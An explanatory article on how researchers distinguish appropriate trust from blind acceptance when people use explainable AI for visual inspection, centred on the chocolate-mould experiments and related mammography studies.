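# Overreliance on explainable AI in visual inspection: how researchers tell trust from blind acceptance

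## AI verdicts, highlights and the meaning of overreliance

Visual inspection means searching an object, or an image of it, for faults or other targets. Radiologists inspect scans for tumours, airport screeners inspect X-ray images of luggage for prohibited items, and factory workers inspect products for defects. AI image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, can do part of this work. They match or surpass people on many images but fail on some that anyone would find easy, so it is common for the AI to give a verdict on each image and a human inspector to make the final decision. This arrangement has no advantage over using the human or the AI alone if the inspector ignores every verdict or accepts every one. Overreliance means depending on the AI more than is appropriate for using it well.

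Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023; peer-reviewed version January 2024), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, used a simple inspection task set in an imaginary chocolate factory. The inspector first reads a one-line AI verdict that the chocolate is either faulty or okay, then sees a photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars in three rows. One bar may have a small defect, such as a fracture, an air bubble or a hair. In part of the experiment, a red box also marks the supposed location of the fault whenever the verdict is "faulty". The inspector presses one key to discard the mould or another to pass it.

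### Verdicts alone and verdicts with highlights

Visual search researchers call the one-line verdict an indirect cue, which indicates whether a target is present but not where it is. The red box is a direct cue, which also shows the location. Chavaillaz, Sauer and colleagues (2018) used this distinction in a luggage screening study with 140 participants. Twenty looked for prohibited items unaided, and the others worked with indirect cues, with direct cues, or with a free choice between no cue and either kind.

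Black-box AI gives a verdict without highlighting anything in the image. Explainable AI (XAI) here means an aid that, when it reports a fault, also highlights the area of the image said to have led to that verdict. The highlight is therefore a claim about what produced the verdict, while an ordinary pointer only shows where to look.

In a working system, that claim comes from separate software called an attribution method, such as the widely used Grad-CAM, which runs on top of the classifier. It estimates how much each area of the image contributed to the classification and displays the result as a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an outline or a box. Because the classifier and the attribution method are different algorithms, either can go wrong on its own. Müller and colleagues point out that different methods applied to the same classifier can mark very different areas. The AI may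 correctly report a fault while the highlight marks an intact area, which researchers call a misplaced highlight.

Researchers hoped highlights would address a weakness of indirect cues. An inspector told only "faulty" still has 81 bars to search. In some earlier studies that Müller and colleagues describe, people with indirect cues simply kept searching for themselves. This protected them against the AI's errors, but they were still doing the entire task, and they often overruled correct verdicts. A highlight makes a verdict quicker to check. The inspector can confirm it at a glance if the box surrounds a visible fracture, and has grounds for doubt if the box surrounds sound chocolate. Müller and colleagues describe the aim as letting people check that a verdict was "the right decision for the right reasons".

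*Why Should I Trust You? (2016)* gives a well-known example of a classifier that relied on the wrong feature. The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Participants then saw ten of its predictions, including two errors, on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At this stage, more than a third trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially once they had seen explanations of individual predictions. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, but the example shows that a highlight can reveal a flaw that a list of right and wrong answers may not.

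It is less clear how far this carries over to inspection, because those participants were judging the classifier, whereas an inspector judges the chocolate. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and separated tasks that focus on the AI from tasks that focus on the image. Benefits were less common in image-focused tasks, like inspection, and were usually limited to cases in which the AI was correct. In AI-focused tasks, the maps tended to help when the AI was wrong.

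Part of the reason may be that a highlight shows which area mattered to the classification but not what the classifier detected there. An inspector who sees a box around a dark spot can't tell from the box whether the system responded to an air bubble or a shadow. Highlights also save effort only in some cases. An "okay" verdict comes with no highlight, so the inspector still has to search the whole mould to confirm it. After a "faulty" verdict, a quick look at the box is enough only if the fault is there. If the highlighted spot is intact, one of the other bars may still have a fault.

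Highlights can still help factory inspectors. In a realistic inspection task reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration (2024)*, workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Their median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with black-box AI. But a lower error rate doesn't show whether inspectors checked the products themselves or simply accepted the verdicts of an AI that was usually right.

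### Errors of the AI and errors of the inspector

Engineers use "miss" and "false alarm" for detection errors by both people and machines, which causes confusion when a person and a machine inspect the same item. Müller and colleagues therefore use the two terms only for the AI. An AI miss is a verdict of "okay" on a faulty item, and an AI false alarm is a verdict of "faulty" on an intact one. An inspector who passes a faulty item makes an omission error, and one who rejects an intact item makes a commission error.

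The AI's errors and the inspector's errors do not always coincide. If the AI raises a false alarm and the inspector checks the boxed bar, finds it sound and passes the mould, the inspector has made no error. An inspector working without any aid can also overlook a hair on the chocolate, which is an omission error.

Research on automation sometimes defines the terms for human error more narrowly, by including the cause of the error. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe errors of commission as acting on a wrong suggestion without verifying it, and errors of omission as failing to act because the aid gave no alert. Under this definition, an omission error can occur only when the aid gives no alert. But an aid may correctly report a fault and highlight the wrong place, and the inspector may then look at the intact bar in the box and pass the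 mould. The broader definition covers this case because it records only what the inspector did with the item, so explaining why the error happened requires separate evidence.

### Trust, reliance and too much reliance

An inspector who goes along with the AI does not necessarily trust it. Lee and See (2004) gave the standard reason in *Trust in automation*, writing that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the automation feed this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow.

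Trust and reliance often diverge because of circumstances. An inspector who trusts the AI may still search every mould because the factory requires it, while one who has little trust in it may follow its verdict because there are only a few seconds to check each mould. Lee and See list time pressure, effort, workload and self-confidence among the factors that intervene, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. Definitions of trust vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude, but also uses "reliance" only for acting on advice. The distinction matters in practice because questionnaires measure only the attitude. In the literature that Müller surveyed, saliency maps often raised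 people's reported trust without improving their joint performance with the AI.

Lee and See warn against treating reliance as all or nothing. In inspection, it has at least two parts: how much the aid guides the search and how much it influences the decision. In the extreme case, blind acceptance, the inspector adopts the verdict without checking the image. An inspector who relies on the aid less than that may check the boxed bar and ignore the other 80, or search the whole mould but let the verdict settle a doubtful case.

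Calling any of these overreliance requires comparing it with some standard of good use. Lee and See use two older terms, misuse for relying on automation inappropriately and disuse for rejecting what it can do. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. They call it overtrust when a person's trust exceeds the system's capabilities. Overtrust is an attitude, so a person can overtrust a system without ever getting the chance to overrely on it.

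Studies of AI advice often use a simpler standard. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, but they consider the constructs behind those metrics still fragmented. The simple definition is easy to score because the experimenter knows which advice was wrong, but it doesn't count blind acceptance as overreliance when the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right about 99 moulds in 100, and an inspector accepts every verdict without looking at the chocolate. By this definition, she overrelies only on the mould the AI gets wrong, and her conduct on the other 99 is faultless, although she did the same thing each time.

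The definition applies to single outcomes, but people worry about overreliance as a way of working. Never looking might be defensible with a cheap product and a very good AI, depending on how the cost of a faulty bar compares with the cost of 99 needless searches. The psychologist Neville Moray similarly criticized research on automation, arguing that nobody can call monitoring insufficient without first working out how much would be optimal.

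### Complacency and automation bias

Two older concepts describe how reliance becomes excessive. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated process too little, typically because other work competes for attention. For example, an inspector who must also pack boxes concentrates on the packing and looks at the moulds only when the system reports a fault, so she takes longer to notice the system's failures. Automation bias occurs in decisions made with an aid, when a person relies on the aid's output instead of looking for information herself and follows it even when better evidence is in front of her. An inspector with no other work who reads "okay" and passes a visibly cracked bar would fit this description.

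In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. In each case, the person gives too little attention to the information that would expose the automation's error. This appears as poor monitoring when the system runs a process, and as omission and commission errors when it offers advice. By attention they mean more than where someone looks, because a person can look straight at the contradicting evidence and fail to take it in.

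Romeo and Conti report that researchers are still divided over automation bias and complacency, with some stressing their different causes and others their overlap. They use the terms interchangeably for simplicity. They also observe that some automation bias seems to be more a matter of decision than of attention, since people tend to avoid mental effort. The attentional account has a practical advantage for studying visual inspection, because researchers can record which parts of the image the inspector examined before deciding.

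### Why agreement reveals so little

Such records matter because the decision alone usually doesn't show how an inspector reached it. Suppose an AI correctly labels a mould "faulty" and marks the fracture with a red box, and two inspectors discard the mould. One looked inside the box and saw the fracture, while the other relied only on the text, yet both gave the same correct answer. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced the person.

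Speed does not reliably separate trust from blind acceptance. An inspector who accepts verdicts blindly should be fast, but so should one who checks them, because the highlight is meant to make checking fast. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. A good AI's verdicts are mostly correct, and an inspector may accept a correct verdict with or without checking it, so most of a day's decisions do not show whether the inspector checked.

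One remedy is to find out what the person would have decided alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* builds on this idea by comparing people's decisions with the best possible combination of the human's and the AI's information. It assumes that people form their own prediction for each case and that researchers have access to the prediction from before the advice arrived. The first assumption excludes anyone who forms no view and waits for the verdict. Collecting the prediction also changes the task. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential procedure, in which people decide in more than one step. If the first step is an unaided judgement of the mould, an inspector who has searched all 81 bars before the verdict appears can no longer skip the search because of it.

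## The test cases that expose blind acceptance

Researchers can detect blind acceptance without asking inspectors for a judgement in advance by planting errors in the aid's output. An inspector who accepts a wrong verdict without looking makes a predictable mistake, and other habits lead to different mistakes. The researchers have to know where every fault is and control what the aid reports, so Müller and colleagues wrote the verdicts and placed the red boxes themselves instead of using a working AI.

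Test cases with errors placed by hand are controlled but artificial. The errors may differ in kind and number from those of a real classifier and attribution method. Müller later excluded studies that used simulated AI from her review of saliency maps, a criterion that would also have excluded her own chocolate experiments.

### How the chocolate experiments worked

Thirty people from a participant pool at TU Dresden, with an average age of 25, took part in Experiment 1. Before the task, they saw enlarged pictures of the six kinds of fault: air bubbles, fractures, hairs, imprints, nuts and scratches. Their task was to pass intact moulds as quickly as possible. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was or suggest how to use it.

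In each trial, the verdict appeared alone on the screen for 1.5 seconds, either "Machine Learning: chocolate is faulty!" in red or "Machine Learning: chocolate is okay!" in white. The photograph of the mould then replaced it, and the participant had five seconds to press a key. If they didn't press one in time, the words "Too slow!" appeared and the trial ended without a decision.

The faults were about 20 pixels across in a photograph 1,180 pixels wide, and participants had to check about 16 bars a second to cover all 81 within the time limit. They could accept the AI's verdict without searching at all. The clock started only when the mould appeared, so a participant who planned to accept the verdict could have a finger on the matching key before seeing the chocolate.

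Each participant worked through one block of 90 trials with black-box AI and another with XAI, and the researchers balanced which came first. Every trial in one person's XAI block matched a trial in another person's black-box block, with the same verdict and the same fault in the same place. The matched trials differed only in whether the box was visible, so easier faults could not explain better performance in one kind of block.

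Before these blocks, participants completed ten practice trials that showed only the AI's verdicts. The AI was right on all ten, so participants didn't see it make an error until their answers counted. Experiment 1 also included three blocks of 30 moulds without any AI, which the researchers added for a separate student project. During a trial, participants could press a key to see an intact mould for comparison.

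### Five trial types

The verdict, the mould and the box combined in five ways.

| Trial type | Verdict | Mould | Red box in the XAI block | Trials per block, Experiment 1 | Trials per block, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 42 | 70 |
| Correct rejection | Okay | Intact | None | 21 | 35 |
| AI miss | Okay | Faulty | None | 9 | 15 |
| AI false alarm | Faulty | Intact | On an intact bar | 9 | 15 |
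| Misplaced highlight | Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar, with the fault elsewhere | 9 | 15 |

Misplaced boxes never appeared next to the fault, because a box was more than twice as wide as a chocolate bar and could have revealed the fault from there. In the black-box block, "misplaced highlight" trials looked exactly like correct detections, but Müller and colleagues kept the label so they could compare each misplaced highlight with its black-box counterpart.

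They put the AI's reliability at 70%, counting misplaced highlights as failures. Its verdicts alone were right for 72 of the 90 moulds, or 80%.

Two thirds of the moulds had a fault. Of the 60 with a "faulty" verdict, 51 (85%) did. In 18 of those 60 trials, the box surrounded sound chocolate. Nine of these 18 moulds had a fault elsewhere and nine were intact, so an inspector who found nothing in the box and passed the mould at that point would be right half the time, though participants could not know this at the outset.

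The proportions would be different in most factories. Faults are usually rarer, and Müller and colleagues note that designers tend to build real systems to err towards false alarms.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray. They separated cases where the software missed a cancer by leaving the image unmarked from cases where it marked only areas away from the cancer. An earlier clinical trial had produced too few of these failures to analyse, about 16 in 180 cases, so the researchers assembled 60 cases in which the software missed 20 of 30 cancers. They tried to disguise the higher failure rate because readers who noticed it might have used the software differently.

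Twenty readers who had the software's prompts recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. The prompts might have misled them, or the cancers might have been too faint for anyone to find. To find out which, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. These readers did significantly better, most of all on the cancers that the software had failed to prompt correctly. The researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, so differences between the readers may have contributed. The chocolate experiments avoid this weakness because the same people worked with and without highlights.

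### What Experiment 2 changed

Two features of Experiment 1 made its errors hard to interpret. First, the faults varied greatly in difficulty, partly because the lighting was uneven and partly because an air bubble stands out more than a fracture. Even an inspector who doesn't intend to search will notice an obvious fault, while a careful inspector may search for the whole five seconds and still pass a mould with a very faint one. Second, participants completed some blocks without the AI, and this practice at finding faults alone might have made them more self-reliant once the AI returned.

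For Experiment 2, Müller and colleagues recruited 30 new participants and used only fractures, the hardest fault to see. They copied one chocolate bar into every position of the mould to make the lighting uniform. They dropped the unaided blocks and the option of looking at an intact mould, and used the time saved to run longer AI blocks of 150 trials, each with 15 AI misses, 15 false alarms and 15 misplaced highlights. The extra trials help in judging individuals, because with only nine trials of a type, one error changes a person's error rate by 11 percentage points.

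The final 30 participants included replacements for four people. One had judged the AI instead of the chocolate, one had fallen asleep, and two could not see the fractures. Those two answered correctly on fewer than 1% of the faulty moulds in the black-box block, where blindly accepting the AI's verdicts would have scored 85%. They apparently saw nothing wrong and overruled the AI almost every time it reported a fault.

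### What four kinds of inspector would do

The design lets researchers predict which errors each way of using the aid should produce. The table below gives the predictions for four inspectors who each keep strictly to one habit. "Fast" means the inspector answers without searching the whole mould.

| Trial type | Accepts the verdict blindly | Checks only the highlight | Checks the highlight, then searches on | Ignores the aid |
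|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Fast and correct | Fast and correct | Fast and correct | Slower; omission error if she overlooks the fault |
| Correct rejection | Fast and correct | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Slow and correct |
| AI miss | Fast omission error | Fast omission error | Slower; omission error if she overlooks the fault | Slower; omission error if she overlooks the fault |
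| AI false alarm | Fast commission error | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Slow and correct |
| Misplaced highlight | Fast and correct | Fast omission error | Slower; omission error if she overlooks the fault | Slower; omission error if she overlooks the fault |

After an "okay" verdict, the inspector who checks only highlights has nothing to check and passes the mould. The two inspectors who search take longest on intact moulds, because on faulty ones they can stop as soon as they find a fault. They should make few commission errors, because the moulds contained no harmless marks that resembled faults. The inspector who ignores the aid should be equally fast and accurate whether the AI detected the fault, missed it or highlighted the wrong bar.

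To tell blind acceptance from checking only the highlights, researchers have to look at which trials an inspector gets wrong, because overall accuracy would be the same for both. In a 90-trial block, an inspector who accepts verdicts blindly makes nine omission errors on the AI misses and nine commission errors on the false alarms. An inspector who checks only the highlight makes nine omission errors on the AI misses and nine more on the misplaced highlights. Both get 18 moulds wrong, an error rate of 20%.

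### Relying on the verdict and relying on the highlight

AI misses and false alarms are the obvious tests of blind acceptance, because the verdict is wrong and anyone who adopts it will be wrong too. When the verdict is right but the highlight is misplaced, blind acceptance leads to the correct decision. Suppose the AI labels a mould of chocolate bars "faulty" and draws a red box around an intact bar on the left, but the fracture is on the far right. An inspector who accepts the verdict without looking correctly discards the mould, while one who checks only inside the box sees intact chocolate and passes the mould, which is an omission error.

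Someone who makes this error has overruled the AI, so she can't have accepted its verdict blindly. But if she stopped searching once she saw that the box was empty, she relied on the highlight. She assumed it contained all the evidence for the verdict, so when she found nothing there, she concluded that the mould was intact. *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, a conference abstract by Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld on this work, describes people who do not trust XAI uncritically but sometimes check only its specific suggestion.

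Her conclusion would seem odd in other tasks. Müller and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a picture "dog" but highlights the grass in the background. Most people would suspect a problem with the AI or its explanation rather than infer that the animal is not a dog, and they could check by looking at the animal. In the chocolate task, checking the verdict means searching the other 80 bars, so it is tempting to judge by the empty box alone.

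A person can therefore rely heavily on one part of the aid's output while rejecting another. When the highlight is misplaced, the inspector rejects the correct advice to discard the mould because she depends too much on the highlight. This complicates the common definition of overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, under which her error would count as underreliance.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, made a similar separation with a real AI model. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge the model's findings on chest X-rays, with explanations in the form of saliency maps, text or both, or with no explanation. Three radiologists assessed whether each finding was correct and rated separately, on a seven-point scale, how much of the explanation was factually correct. This gave four combinations:

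- **Convincing:** the finding is right and the explanation is good, as in a correct detection with the box on the fault.
- **Confusing:** the finding is right but the explanation is poor, as with a misplaced highlight.
- **Revealing:** the finding is wrong and the explanation is poor, as in a false alarm with the box on sound chocolate.
- **Misleading:** the finding is wrong but the explanation is good.

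The chocolate task has no equivalent of the misleading explanations in the X-ray cases. In one of those cases, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI. A box on an intact mould can only surround intact chocolate, so people can see at a glance that it is wrong. The chocolate experiments can show whether people check a highlight, but not whether a persuasive one would lead them to accept a wrong verdict.

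### Strategies that the table cannot separate

If an inspector answers quickly and correctly on a false alarm, she did not blindly accept the AI's report on that trial, but her answer doesn't show how thoroughly she searched. She may have seen that the box was empty and stopped there. She may also have glanced over the rest of the mould. Or she may tend to pass any mould in which no fault catches her eye, whatever the AI reports. She would be right in all three cases, because the mould is intact and she misses no fault by stopping early.

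Misplaced highlights help to separate these cases. In both a misplaced highlight and a false alarm, the verdict is "faulty" and the highlighted bar is sound, so an inspector can't tell them apart until she looks beyond the box. If she stops at the box, she will be right on only one of them, whereas an effective search would make her right on both. The black-box twin helps identify an inspector who passes moulds readily in any case, since she should miss the fault about as often without a box as with one.

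Omission errors on misplaced highlights are also ambiguous. The inspector may have stopped at the empty box, or may have kept searching and still missed the fracture, especially in Experiment 2. A slower error suggests that the inspector kept searching, but no sharp cutoff in response time separates the two cases. Müller and colleagues also removed every trial in which time ran out, 0.6% of the data in Experiment 1 and 4% in Experiment 2. This may have excluded some of the most thorough searches, because inspectors who keep searching are more likely to reach the time limit.

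Correct answers on trials with misplaced highlights are also hard to interpret. Someone who discards the mould may have accepted the AI's verdict, found the real fault, or mistaken something inside the highlighted box for a fault, and participants never pointed to what they had seen. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that performance data alone cannot show which of these happened. They thought blind acceptance unlikely, because people who can check an aid usually do, and they recorded eye movements to find out.

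Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, could identify correct decisions based on the wrong evidence because readers in the earlier clinical trial had marked each suspicious area on a diagram. Among the less obvious cancers, about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a patient were responses to something other than the cancer. The number of these decisions was 196 both with and without the software, so people can be right for the wrong reason even when no aid has misled them.

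Inspectors may also mix habits. Someone could search the whole mould after every "okay" verdict but look only in the box after every "faulty" one. She would do well on AI misses and badly on misplaced highlights, a combination that matches none of the four columns. Group averages make mixtures harder to see. If half of all misplaced highlights lead to errors, every inspector may be stopping early half the time, or half the inspectors may always do so and the rest never. The clinical trial behind the mammography data found no significant average effect of the software on its 50 readers, but later analyses suggested that it helped some readers with some cases and harmed others.

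### What the researchers expected

Müller and colleagues predicted how performance would differ between the XAI and black-box blocks. They expected highlights to make people faster but no more accurate on average across the five trial types, because gains in accuracy on some types would cancel losses on others.

For correct detections, the researchers predicted faster answers and fewer errors with highlights. For correct rejections, no box appears in either block, so they thought performance might be the same. But people might also pass the mould faster in the XAI block, either because an explainable system seems more trustworthy in general (a halo effect) or because they take the absence of a box as further evidence that nothing is wrong (a reassurance effect). The researchers considered the same possibilities for AI misses, where misplaced reassurance would also cause more omission errors.

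For false alarms, the researchers expected faster answers without more commission errors. Earlier research on visual cues had suggested that false alarms were especially harmful, but it often used images full of ambiguous objects, where a cue can lead someone to mistake a harmless shape for a target. A sound chocolate bar has little that an inspector could mistake for a defect. For misplaced highlights, the researchers predicted faster answers and more omission errors, because people would find no defect in the highlighted box and stop looking. Both predictions describe an inspector who checks only the highlighted area.

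Comparing the blocks cannot by itself detect people who always accept verdicts blindly. Their answers depend only on the verdict, which is the same with and without a box, so they would show no difference between the two blocks. People who ignore the aid completely would also show no difference. To tell the two groups apart, researchers have to look at the error rates themselves, because someone who always accepts the verdict would get every AI miss and every false alarm wrong in both blocks.

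## What errors and response times have shown

Highlights made people faster and more accurate overall in both chocolate experiments. In Experiment 1, the error rate fell from 14.3% with black-box AI to 8.7% with XAI, and the average response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. In Experiment 2, where every fault was a fracture, the error rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

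These totals mostly reflect correct detections, which made up almost half of the trials. When Müller and colleagues gave the five trial types equal weight, responses were still faster with XAI, but the difference in errors disappeared, as they had predicted, because gains on some trial types cancelled losses on others. The error rates were 13.9% and 13.5% in Experiment 1, and 23.5% and 23.2% in Experiment 2.

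In the table below, the number before each arrow is the average with black-box AI and the number after it is the average with XAI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Trial type | Errors, Exp. 1 (%) | Errors, Exp. 2 (%) | Time, Exp. 1 (s) | Time, Exp. 2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3 → 5.0* | 32.7 → 1.9* | 1.6 → 1.1* | 3.2 → 1.2* |
| Correct rejection | 1.9 → 1.1 | 2.8 → 2.2 | 2.6 → 2.3* | 3.7 → 3.5* |
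| AI miss | 23.3 → 25.9 | 43.1 → 50.9 | 1.6 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 3.0 |
| AI false alarm | 7.9 → 8.1 | 9.5 → 6.7 | 2.9 → 2.4* | 4.1 → 3.1* |
| Misplaced highlight | 17.2 → 27.4* | 29.3 → 54.1* | 1.6 → 1.7 | 3.1 → 2.9 |

### Gains on correct detections and losses on misplaced highlights

With black-box AI in Experiment 2, participants passed about a third of the moulds that the AI had correctly called faulty. They had read its verdict, looked for the fracture, failed to find it and overruled the AI. If they had accepted its advice blindly, they would have made no errors on these trials. When a red box marked the fracture, participants overruled the AI on only 1.9% of such trials. The largest effect of the highlights was therefore to stop people from rejecting correct advice, a problem of too little reliance.

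Someone who accepted every AI verdict without looking would have misjudged 20% of the moulds in either block. In Experiment 2, participants misjudged an average of 24.3% with black-box AI, but fewer than 20% with highlights. In Experiment 1, where many faults were easier to see, they misjudged fewer than 20% in both blocks.

Misplaced highlights had the opposite effect. When the AI again reported a fault correctly but put the box around sound chocolate, participants in Experiment 2 passed more than half of the faulty moulds. This fits the prediction that people would check the box, find nothing there and stop searching too soon.

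Highlights prevented many more errors than they added because misplaced highlights were rarer than correct detections. In a block of 150 moulds, highlights prevented about 22 errors on the 70 correct detections and added about four on the 15 misplaced highlights. A factory whose attribution method marked the wrong place more often would benefit less.

Experiment 2 had larger effects in both directions, probably because its faults were harder to find. A highlight can do little to help or mislead someone who notices a fault at once, and many faults in Experiment 1 were easy to see. Participants made errors on about 4% of the moulds with air bubbles or nuts, but on 45% of those with fractures.

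The clearest evidence against blind acceptance comes from false alarms, where the AI called an intact mould "faulty". A participant who always adopted the verdict would have rejected all of these moulds, but the error rates were between 6.7% and 9.5%. The wrong verdicts still had some influence, since people in Experiment 2 rejected intact moulds significantly more often after "faulty" than after "okay". The standard deviation across participants was much larger than the average error rate, which suggests a few people made most of these errors.

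AI misses fall between these extremes. In the XAI block of Experiment 2, participants passed 50.9% of the fractured moulds that the AI had missed, so they caught about half. They must have searched many moulds for themselves, but half is a poor result if the factory employs inspectors to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Faster decisions without a highlight

Participants were about 0.3 seconds faster on correct rejections in the XAI block of Experiment 1 and 0.2 seconds faster in Experiment 2, although these trials had no box in either block.

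Müller and colleagues suggest that this was the reassurance effect they had considered beforehand, in which people take the absence of a box as a sign that the mould is intact. A halo effect would produce the same result, and the experiments do not separate the two.

The idea of reassurance came from mammography. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a clinical trial in which each reader judged the same cases with and without the software, at least a week apart. Readers changed their decision about recalling the patient in about 28% of comparisons. With the software, they tended to move towards the correct decision not to recall healthy patients they were unsure about without it. There was no similar pattern for cancers. The researchers thought that readers might be using the absence of prompts as reassurance, but could not rule out ordinary changes of mind between the two readings.

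The absence of a prompt could reassure a reader in two ways. She may search the image less carefully and overlook a cancer, or she may notice a suspicious area and decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. In the second case, she is using a detection aid for diagnosis, which its designers did not intend. The chocolate task leaves less room for this second kind of error, since every deviation in a chocolate bar counts as a fault.

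Müller and colleagues give two reasons for not treating the faster correct rejections as overreliance. First, the gain in speed was small, and participants still spent longer on these moulds than on most others. Second, if they had blindly accepted "okay" whenever no box appeared, they should have made more omission errors on AI misses in the XAI block, but the increase was not significant.

The response times are good evidence against blind acceptance. Participants in Experiment 2 took an average of 3.5 of the five seconds available, whereas an inspector who had already decided to accept "okay" could press the key as soon as the mould appeared.

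The evidence from AI misses is weaker. Errors rose in both experiments, by 2.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The increase in Experiment 2 was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that highlights raised these errors. But with 30 participants and 15 AI misses per block, a true increase well above 7.8 points is still possible.

Müller and colleagues suggest why reassurance might shorten correct rejections without affecting AI misses. In about half of the moulds that the AI had missed, participants found the fracture before reassurance could persuade them to stop searching. An intact mould has no fracture to end the search, so the search lasts longer and reassurance can shorten it more. On this account, reassurance would most impair the detection of faults that people find only near the end of a search.

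### Less search without blind acceptance

Müller and colleagues conclude that overreliance "did not appear to be a problem" in their study, but they warn in their abstract that XAI can "discourage people from investing effort into their own information analysis". The two statements are compatible if the conclusion refers to blind acceptance and the warning to reduced search.

The researchers looked for several signs of blind acceptance and did not find them. If participants had trusted the system too much to notice that a box was empty, they would have answered quickly, rejected intact moulds after false alarms and been highly accurate on misplaced highlights. Instead, they rejected few intact moulds and became much less accurate on misplaced highlights. The warning is based on those same errors and on eye-movement records showing that participants spent less time searching outside the box.

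Participants did not accept the aid's verdicts blindly, but they may still have relied on it inappropriately. They depended on the highlight to show them where the evidence was, and this led them to reject correct verdicts. This could be counted as overreliance, or as sensible behaviour if a thorough search of 80 more bars is rarely worthwhile.

The data give a rough idea of what participants gained and lost by searching less. False alarms and misplaced highlights can be considered together because the box looks empty in both cases. Across these 30 moulds in Experiment 2, highlights reduced the average response time from 3.6 to 3.0 seconds per mould and increased the error rate from about 19% to about 30%, or about three more errors per participant. Stopping at the empty box every time would have produced errors on half of these moulds, so the average participant did search further.

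Müller and colleagues did not define how much checking would be optimal in the chocolate task, so it is unclear whether participants searched enough. The researchers suggest that participants may have been economical rather than irrational, basing their decision on the evidence that was easy to check. The claim "Overreliance was not a problem" is therefore stronger than the error rates support. The error rates show that blind acceptance was rare, and that highlights could make people search too little to find a fault that the AI had correctly reported.

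### Errors that people would have made without the aid

An inspector who passes a faulty mould after the AI calls it "okay" might have missed the fault without the AI too. To attribute omission errors to the aid, researchers need to show that people miss the faults in the same images less often without it. The same applies to attributing errors to one feature of the aid, such as the highlight.

In Experiment 2, participants passed 54.1% of fractured moulds with a misplaced highlight and 29.3% of their black-box twins, which had no highlight. More than half of the errors would probably have occurred anyway, because the fractures were hard to see. The misplaced highlight accounts for the remaining difference of about 25 percentage points.

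When the AI missed a fault, participants received the wrong verdict "okay" in both the black-box and explainable-AI blocks. Comparing the blocks therefore shows only whether a system that can highlight faults makes the error worse, not how much harm the verdict does by itself. That harm could be considerable even if the two blocks had identical error rates.

In the black-box block of Experiment 2, people passed 43.1% of the faulty moulds when the AI called them "okay" and about 30% when it called them "faulty". The type of fault was the same, so the verdict probably affected either how hard people looked or how they resolved their doubts. But the AI gave a verdict in every condition, so it is unclear whether a wrong "okay" made people miss fractures they would otherwise have found, or a correct "faulty" encouraged them to keep searching for fractures they would otherwise have missed.

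In the XAI block, participants made about as many errors when the AI highlighted the wrong bar (54.1%) as when it missed a fault and called the mould fine (50.9%). Müller and colleagues point out that misplaced highlights significantly worsened performance relative to their black-box counterparts because those came with a correct verdict, which gave people a better starting point. A misplaced highlight largely cancelled the benefit of being told that there was a fault.

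Experiment 1 included blocks without AI. Müller and colleagues found that people made fewer errors overall with XAI than with black-box AI or no aid, and that error rates did not differ between the latter two. They considered the benefit of XAI surprising because an earlier review had suggested that aids tend to lose their advantage once reliability drops below about 70%. But overall error rates can't show what happened on AI misses. Black-box verdicts could have helped people on some moulds and misled them on others, leaving their overall error rate the same as without aid.

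Alberdi and colleagues had a baseline without the software for each kind of case. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions to recall patients with cancer. The last two columns leave out six cancers that were probably impossible to see.

| Software's output | Without software | With software | Without, six cancers removed | With, six cancers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked correctly | 90% | 81% | 90% | 81% |
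| Marks only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% | 67% | 55% |
| No marks | 46% | 21% | 54% | 33% |

With the software, readers were wrong in 79% of decisions on cancers it had not marked. The comparison group, working without the software, was wrong in 54%, so much of the problem lay in the images. The 25-point difference is the evidence that the software misled people, and the researchers could not have measured it by testing readers only with the software.

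The researchers also told six experienced readers where each of the six cancers was and asked how difficult it would be to detect. Some of the cancers remained invisible to at least two of these readers, even under a magnifying glass. Removing the six doubtful cases narrowed the difference on unmarked cancers from 25 to 21 points, but the difference remained highly significant. Difficult images therefore explain many of the errors in both groups, but not why readers with the software made more errors.

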